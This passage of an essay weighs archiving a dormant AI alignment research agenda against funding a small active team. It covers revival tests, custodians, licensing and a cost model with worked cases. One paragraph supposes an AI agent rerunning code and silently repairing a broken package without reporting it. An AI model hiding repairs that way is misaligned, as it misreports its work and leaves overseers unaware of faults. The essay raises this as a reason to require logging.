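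The examiner, rather than the team, scores the testers' work because the team has money at stake. A former member can comment on the testers' choice of problem, since a good choice may differ from the model answer. The archive passes if each tester scores at least six of the eight points, with no zeros. The list of faults is more useful than the score because it shows the team what to fix.

The first revival test should take place about three months before the grant ends. Once the team has fixed any faults, the same tester can rerun the code, as the AEA's students do with resubmitted packages. But somebody new should repeat any failed task that involves explanation, because the first tester will know things that may not be in the archive. The funder should run another full test two years later, while it still has the original researchers on retainer, and then every three to five years.

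A forty-hour limit may be too short. Brodeur's teams worked for 13 days on average, and some took far longer, though they were also testing whether each finding held up under other methods. If testers run out of time while making steady progress, the examiner should record how far they got and extend the limit.

The testers' experience can also affect the score. More experienced teams in Brodeur's study found that fewer results held up, perhaps because they were better at spotting problems. The funder should hire people with similar experience each time, or it won't know whether a lower score means the archive has decayed.

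Ten hours for the examiner and four for a former member bring one round to 94 hours, or $9,400 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, plus GPU time. A funder with many small grants could test a random sample of them, as long as no team knows in advance whether it will be chosen.

### Where an AI agent can help

An AI agent can do most of the first task, and a funder could have one rerun the package every year for a few dollars plus GPU time. The agent should work on a copy and log every change it makes, because if it repairs a broken package without reporting the repair, the funder won't learn about the fault.

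An agent's failure is often informative, for example when it reports a missing file and a person can confirm the file is missing. Its success shows only that the code still works. Agents have been poor at choosing and pursuing research questions, so they can't yet show whether the archive would help a person do so. They also can't show whether people find the explanations clear, because they can read a thousand pages of notes in minutes, far faster than a newcomer. The funder needs human testers for the other three tasks.

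### Keeping the archive safe

Once the archive passes its revival test, a custodian has to keep it usable after the grantee has closed. For particle physics data, CERN's *Preserving particle physics data* recommends making copies, converting old formats while people can still read them, and maintaining steady funding and scientific supervision. A storage company can make the copies, but someone trained in alignment has to judge whether the files still make sense.

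At least two organisations should each hold a copy, under separate accounts. Two websites may rent storage from the same cloud company, so the funder should ask where the files are physically stored. The custodian should recompute the checksums every year and replace any file that no longer matches. The funder should keep its own list of checksums so it can tell which copy is intact if they differ.

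Regular checks matter as much as the second copy. Suppose each copy independently has a 3% chance of being lost in any year. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance that both are gone is (1 − 0.97¹⁰)², or about 7%. If the custodian checks every year and replaces any lost copy, both must be lost in the same year, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening over ten years. The 3% is illustrative, and the real risk is higher if one event, such as an unpaid bill, can destroy both copies.

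Newcomers also need legal permission to use the files. Without a licence, copyright generally prevents them from copying or changing the code, and if the grantee has dissolved, there may be nobody left to ask. The team should choose licences before it deposits anything, and if a university owns the work, the university has to agree to them. MIT or Apache 2.0 suits code, and Creative Commons Attribution suits text and most data. Fine-tuned weights usually have to follow the base model's licence, so the archive needs a copy of that licence too.

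The custodian needs its own permission to copy the files, convert them and pass them to a successor. It should also control the account that holds them, because an archive in a departed researcher's personal account may disappear when a payment card expires.

### Choosing a custodian

Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive started by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code with its full history. It computes each item's identifier from the contents, so newcomers can check that they have the right version. Zenodo, a free repository run by CERN, accepts almost any research file.

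| Custodian | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Public code and its history | Doesn't store datasets or model weights |
| Zenodo | Replication packages, written records and small models | Normally limits each record to 50 gigabytes |
| A university | Restricted files, with staff who can review requests for access | Storage may depend on one researcher's job or one department's budget |
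| A commercial host, such as Hugging Face | Large models that newcomers can load directly | The terms, prices and owner can change |

None of these suits a whole experimental agenda on its own. For a small agenda, a sensible arrangement is to put the code in Software Heritage, the whole archive except large models in Zenodo, and the large models on Hugging Face. A second copy of everything can go to a university or into deep archive storage that the funder pays for.

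Hugging Face shows why a funder should ask about changes of ownership. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026) and still needs regulators' approval (Hale, *'The planets aligned'*, 2026).

There is no sign that Nvidia plans to remove anyone's models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the site will keep supporting open models from every developer and won't require Nvidia hardware. But his statement doesn't cover what matters most for a dormant agenda, such as storage prices or how long the company will keep files that nobody downloads. Hale adds that Nvidia warned of government restrictions in its filing with the US financial regulator,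 and Nvidia's good intentions would not prevent those.

A change of owner can also lead other companies to withdraw their services. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company. Cursor's users will lose access to those models because of a dispute between two other firms.

A funder that pays a custodian should ask for a year's notice before the custodian closes, changes owner or raises its prices, and for the right to download everything during that year. A free service won't sign such a contract, so the funder has to rely on the second copy instead.

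The funder should also name a successor custodian at the start and get its written agreement to take the archive. Transfers can leave work to be done after the move. For example, the AEA Data Editor's *Licensing Guidance* page mentions a project to improve the descriptions of packages that the association moved to the repository it has used since July 2019. A trial transfer of one package, while the original team can still answer questions, would show whether the descriptions, licences and access rules remain intact after the move.

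## The cost of archiving compared with a small active team

Over five years, archiving an agenda costs a small fraction of what it costs to keep a team working on it. But if the funder needs the agenda, an active team can be ready months sooner than one starting from the archive. The choice depends mainly on how likely the funder is to need the agenda and what those months would be worth.

### What small teams cost

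Grant records give a rough idea of team budgets, though many don't state how long the money has to last. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that the institute launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average is about £450,000, but calculating a yearly cost would require the length of each project.

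OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, gave $7.5 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods don't scale, which is similar to the reason someone would fund research as insurance.

A few grants do have a stated length. Four Canadian academic projects in the same programme each receive $165,000 for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The amounts are presumably in Canadian dollars and probably don't cover the professors' salaries, which universities normally pay. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) caps grants at £100,000 (about $126,000 at the exchange rate Business Today used) for up to 12 months of work, mainly by one early-career researcher. Independent researchers can cost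 much less. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a 2023 grant of $25,000 that paid for six months of one person's work.

Experienced researchers cost more, and that cost is probably rising. Resolution is a new nonprofit formed by members of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. It hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but the cost per researcher is unknown because the announcement doesn't give the length of the grant.

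Dividing a nonprofit's spending by its number of staff can also overestimate what a researcher costs, because the spending may include grants to other organisations. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists a single grant of $4,553,935 from the Center to METR, an organisation that began as one of its programmes. Including that grant would greatly inflate the estimate for that year.

The example below uses an estimate of $1 million a year for a team of four experienced researchers, including GPU time and overheads. A team of two junior researchers could cost a quarter as much.

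### What the archive costs

The archive figures in this table are also estimates, based on the hours from earlier sections at $100 an hour and an agenda with ten studies that each merit a full replication package.

| Item | Set-up | Yearly | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten replication packages | $30,000 | $300 | Estimate |
| Preserved models | $2,000 | $300 | Estimate, with storage at current prices |
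| Written records | $8,000 | Almost nothing | Estimate |
| Recorded explanations | $12,400 | $1,600 | Estimate, with two years of retainers spread over five |
| Revival tests | $9,400 | $3,800 | Estimate, with two more tests in five years |
| Custodian's staff time | None | $4,000 | Estimate |
| **Whole archive** | **$61,800** | **$10,000** | Estimate |
| One independent researcher | None | $50,000 | Manifund grant from 2023, scaled to a year |
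| One early-career researcher | None | Up to $126,000 | Cooperative AI Foundation limit for 2025 |
| One academic project | None | $165,000, presumably Canadian | Grants reported by Brooks |
| Four experienced researchers | None | $1 million | Estimate |

The worked case allows $150,000 for set-up, more than twice the total in the table, because the estimates may be too low. The set-up cost has little effect on the result.

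### The cost model

An archive is cheaper than a team when

*A* + *mW* + *q*(*R*ₐ + *L* × *d*ₐ) < *TW* + *q*(*R*ₜ + *L* × *d*ₜ) − *V*

The left side is the expected cost of the archive (subscript *a*), and the right side is that of the team (subscript *t*). Each includes what the funder pays while waiting, plus the cost of restarting multiplied by the chance that a restart is needed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
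|---|---|---|
| *A* | Cost of setting up the archive | $150,000 |
| *m* | Yearly upkeep of the archive | $10,000 |
| *T* | Yearly cost of the team | $1 million |
| *W* | Expected years of waiting | 4.5 |
| *q* | Chance that the funder needs the agenda | 20% |
| *R*ₐ − *R*ₜ | Extra cost of restarting from the archive | $1.5 million |
| *d*ₐ − *d*ₜ | Extra delay when restarting from the archive | 9 months |
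| *L* | Loss from each month of delay | Unknown |
| *V* | Value of the team's work while it waits | Zero at first |

The funder commits to five years and has a 20% chance of needing the agenda in that time. If the need arises, it is equally likely to do so at any point, so the funder pays for 2.5 years on average. Otherwise, it pays for all five years. The expected wait is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.5 years.

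A team also has some restart cost, because a group of four has to grow before it can take on a main approach. The model therefore uses only the difference between the two options' restart costs. Four newcomers who spent nine months catching up would cost $750,000 at the team's yearly rate. Doubling that to $1.5 million allows for recruitment, porting and false starts. No data supports either the nine months or the doubling.

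Fundraising might account for little of the delay. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. But Resolution's founders were already well known, so newcomers reviving an old agenda might wait longer. Most of the nine months would go to finding people and giving them time to learn the agenda.

### A worked case

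If delay costs nothing, the archive's expected cost is

$150,000 + (4.5 × $10,000) + (0.2 × $1.5 million) = $495,000

The team costs 4.5 × $1 million, or $4.5 million. Both figures leave out the restart cost and delay that the two options share.

The archive saves about $4 million but has a 20% chance of causing nine months of extra delay, or an expected delay of 1.8 months. The team is therefore the better choice only if each month of delay costs more than about $2.2 million.

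That threshold of $2.2 million a month is easier to judge as a total, which is about $20 million over nine months. If the funder would pay that much to have the agenda ready nine months sooner once it learned that the favoured approaches had failed, it should pay for the team now.

A large funder might well choose to pay for a small active team. Coefficient Giving has already committed up to $160 million to Resolution, whose founders admit that all of their approaches could fail. A funder with $5 million in total could not afford a team, so the archive is the obvious choice for them.

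*L* should be what a funder would really pay, from a limited budget, to avoid a month's delay. Some funders will want to use a much higher figure. Suppose one values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion and thinks a month's delay would add one chance in a million that it happens. Each month then costs $10 million, which easily justifies funding the team. But the same reasoning would justify funding almost any alignment project, and the funder can't afford them all. The $4 million could also reduce the risk if it went to another team.

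### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how much a month's delay would have to cost before the team became the better choice. A higher chance of needing the agenda also shortens the expected wait, and the figures include this effect.

| Change to the worked case | Threshold per month of delay |
|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million |
| 5% chance of needing the agenda | $10.2 million |
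| 50% chance of needing the agenda | $0.6 million |
| Two-year commitment instead of five | $0.7 million |
| Ten-year commitment | $4.7 million |
| Team's work worth $2 million | $1.1 million |
| Team's work worth $4 million | Almost zero |
| Archive set-up costs $450,000 | $2.1 million |

Tripling the set-up cost barely changes the threshold, so a funder should not save money by commissioning a poor archive. Spending another $100,000 on archiving to shorten the extra delay from nine months to eight would pay for itself if a month's delay costs more than $500,000.

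The chance of needing the agenda matters far more, and the funder has to guess it. Nobody has a record of how often alignment researchers return to an abandoned line of work because the favoured approaches failed. Two reasonable people could estimate it at 5% and 50%, and their thresholds would differ by a factor of 16.

A small active team is a better choice than archiving if its work is worth at least 89% of what the team costs, even when delay costs nothing. A funder who values the work that highly already has reason to pay for it and has little need for the insurance argument. The choice is harder for agendas whose everyday results seem to be worth perhaps a quarter or half of the team's cost.

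### If revival from the archive fails

The worked case optimistically assumes that newcomers always succeed in restarting the agenda. If they fail 30% of the time, and the funder must then spend another $4 million and two more years rebuilding the agenda from its published papers, the threshold falls from $2.2 million a month to about $1.2 million.

If revival fails and there is no time for a second attempt, the funder loses whatever the agenda would have been worth. With a 20% chance of needing the agenda and a 30% chance that revival fails, the chance of this loss is 6%. Keeping a small team active is then worth the extra $4 million if the loss would be more than about $67 million, even when delay costs nothing. If each month of delay also costs $1 million, that threshold falls to $37 million.

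The 30% is only an illustration, but a revival test would give the funder at least a rough figure for its own archive.

Teams can fail too, so what matters is the difference between the team's risk and the archive's. If the team has a 20% chance of being unable to deliver when the funder needs it, the archive adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk. The loss would then have to exceed $200 million to justify the team.

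### What an active team adds

A team can keep an agenda up to date by testing old findings on new models and dropping problems that others have solved, and it can teach newcomers as it works. An archive preserves the agenda as it was when the researchers left, so newcomers have to catch up on everything that has happened since.

Resolution argues that agendas also progress by filling gaps in one another. Singular learning theory, which Timaeus works on, might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight, which covers methods such as debate, might supply that aim. Resolution also expects some ideas from agent foundations to be useful for existing language models. Researchers in other areas are unlikely to discover such uses by searching an archive. A team that talks to them regularly has a much better chance, though Resolution uses this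 argument to justify its own existence and has only begun to test it.

Someone on an active team may also notice when the agenda is needed, because team members read new papers and would recognize a failure their methods could address. With an archive, the funder has to watch for such failures itself.

Timaeus shows how much a small team can grow. It started with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023 and later merged into Resolution. Treating the new grant like an investment in a company, Manifund calculates that its stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. Manifund was raising money and picked this example from its successes, so the case doesn't show how often small teams do this well. Timaeus was also trying to grow from the start, whereas a team kept as insurance might stay at four people for years.

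### How a team can drift or stagnate

A team that nobody urgently needs can lose its purpose. Good researchers want to work on problems that matter now, and the funder has told them that theirs probably don't. Those who stay may produce small variations on old results, or gradually move to more popular work while keeping the old agenda's name.

Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches, and that people who join to do something different find it hard to resist urgent work. It worries that the same could happen to its own staff. If researchers who founded an organisation to pursue varied approaches expect this problem, a funder should expect it in a team of four.

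Small organisations also change for ordinary reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which studies how to prevent conflict involving powerful AI systems, called 2025 a year of significant transition after its executive director stepped down. It was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. If a funder leaves, others may not replace it. In the first round of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fund, 60 of more than 800 applications succeeded, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

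A team's full cost also includes the work its members could have done elsewhere, which matters more now that money is less scarce. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone could be 13 times as large. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to help found organisations is now one of the main limits on spending. An insurance team of four experienced people could therefore cost the field more than $1 million a year, because each might otherwise have led an active agenda.

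This partly supports hiring junior researchers instead. They cost less, and good ones should be available because Resolution doesn't plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. But unless one of the original researchers stays to teach them, they have to learn the agenda from the archive, like any other newcomers.

Funders who start with a team can reduce these risks by making the archive first. They can then close the team at any time without losing the agenda. They can also use the same revival test to check whether the team still has the skills the archive was meant to preserve.

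### A part-time maintainer

A funder can also pay for the archive and employ one researcher half-time to look after it. The maintainer would keep the code running, try the main method on a new model each year, answer questions and watch for signs that the agenda is needed. The small yearly experiment matters because someone who only updates software will soon lose the judgement the funder is paying for.

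If a full-time experienced researcher costs $250,000 a year, a half-time maintainer costs $125,000 a year, or about $560,000 over the expected wait. Suppose the maintainer halves the extra restart cost to $750,000 and cuts the extra delay from nine months to five. The table shows the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars.

| Option | Delay costs $250,000 a month | Delay costs $1 million a month | Delay costs $5 million a month |
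|---|---|---|---|
| Archive alone | 0.9 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Archive and half-time maintainer | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Team of four | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under these assumptions, the archive alone is cheapest when a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million, and the team is cheapest above about $3.6 million. The maintainer is cheapest between those figures, even where the archive and the team cost the same.

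The result depends on the maintainer saving four months. A maintainer who saved only one month and $240,000 would never be the cheapest option, whatever the cost of delay. The saving is most plausible if the maintainer is one of the original researchers, or learned from them before they left. It is also more plausible if newcomers would struggle mainly with judgement rather than missing files, because the maintainer can teach several people at once.

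Few ambitious researchers would want to spend years in a half-time post maintaining an agenda that most of the field has abandoned, and if the maintainer leaves, the funder has only the archive. A university could combine the post with half-time work on a related active agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid £166,370 between 2021 and 2023 to help an Oxford laboratory add its first postdoctoral researcher, so half of such a post need not be expensive. Because only the active work will have deadlines, the contract should name a few things the maintainer must deliver each year.

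### More frequent revival tests

Testing the archive every year is a much cheaper middle option. The upkeep figure already includes two tests in five years, so annual testing would add three more, for about $28,000 plus GPU time.

After each test, two more people have spent a week on the agenda. If the funder can hire some of them for the revival, they will need less time to catch up. If there is a 20% chance that the agenda will be needed, saving half a month is worth the $28,000 as long as a month's delay costs more than about $280,000.

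The tests also reduce the risk of a failed revival. Cutting that risk from 30% to 25% would lower the overall chance of losing the agenda by one percentage point. This would justify the cost if the funder valued avoiding the loss of a needed agenda at more than $2.8 million, which is a small amount for a funder who has considered paying for a team.

Testing an archive doesn't update the agenda or produce new results, and it is much less useful if the funder does nothing about a bad score. Before each test, the funder should decide what score would lead it to repair the archive, hire a maintainer or stop paying. Yearly tests are probably too frequent for a mathematical agenda with no software that could stop working.

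### Conceptual and experimental agendas

Conceptual agendas need little equipment, so their teams are cheaper. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which is developing a mathematical theory of AI agents, was looking for money to hire its third researcher when Kosoy appealed for donations in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but the appeal raised nothing. Conceptual researchers also depend less on AI companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that people can pursue conceptual approaches outside the leading laboratories, but that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

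The comparison below uses the same five-year commitment and 20% chance of needing the agenda. The extra restart cost is one and a half times the team's yearly budget, as in the main case. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Conceptual agenda | Experimental agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the team | $400,000 | $1.5 million |
| Archive set-up | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly upkeep | $5,000 | $15,000 |
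| Extra restart cost | $600,000 | $2.25 million |
| Extra delay | 9 months | 9 months |
| Threshold per month of delay | $0.9 million | $3.4 million |

So a funder should be more willing to keep a conceptual team than an experimental one, mainly because the conceptual team costs less. Newcomers to a mathematical agenda may catch up faster, since they can check every proof themselves, but even if the extra delay is only five months, the threshold rises to $1.6 million, still less than half the experimental figure. They may instead take longer, as the many misreadings of MIRI's papers suggest, which would strengthen the case for keeping a conceptual team.

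The table leaves out an advantage of keeping an experimental team active. Experimental findings go out of date as developers release new models, and an active team can repeat the main experiments on each generation. If that work is worth $2 million over the five years, the experimental threshold falls to $2.2 million. The team might also find that the effect it studies has disappeared, and the funder could then stop paying. With an archive, the funder might not learn this until it had spent millions on a revival.

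A part-time maintainer could do much of this updating for an experimental agenda, since AI agents can now do a lot of the engineering. Archiving a conceptual agenda with a team of two saves less, because a half-time maintainer is equivalent to a quarter of the staff, so the funder may prefer to keep both researchers.

### When there is little time to restart

The comparison so far assumes that each month of delay costs the same amount. If AI progress is fast, the funder may instead face a deadline. According to Resolution, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be only a few years away.

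Suppose a team needs three months to get ready and newcomers with an archive need 12. The team is worth its extra cost only if the funder has between three and 12 months' warning, because with less warning neither group can help, and with more both can.

The next table assumes that any length of warning up to a maximum is equally likely. The last column shows how much having the agenda ready in time must be worth for the team to be the better choice. It uses the costs from the main case and counts no other loss from delay.

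| Longest possible warning | Chance that only the team is ready in time | Value needed to justify the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | $27 million |
| 2 years | 37.5% | $53 million |
| 5 years | 15% | $134 million |

Fast progress also shortens the time the funder has to support the team. With a two-year commitment and at most a year's warning, the last figure falls to about $9 million. A funder that expects superintelligence within a few years, with some warning, therefore has a good reason to keep a team. If it expects only a few weeks' warning, even a team of four would be too slow, and the funder should either fund the agenda now as a main approach or spend the money on something else.

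AI agents could shorten the restart, mainly by porting the code. Resolution says models don't yet match the research taste of the best people, but it is betting that researchers can compensate for this.

The funder can also gain time by starting the revival before it is sure it needs the agenda. A false alarm would add at least the $1.5 million in extra restart costs. Even with two false alarms in five years, the archive would cost around $3.5 million, compared with $4.5 million for the team. After the first alarm, the funder would have people who knew the agenda, so restarting it again might take less time.

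The funder needs to decide in advance what should trigger a revival. For debate, the trigger could be two independent teams finding that judges accept obfuscated arguments from a current model. The original researchers can suggest triggers before they leave, and the funder should name the person who will check for them.
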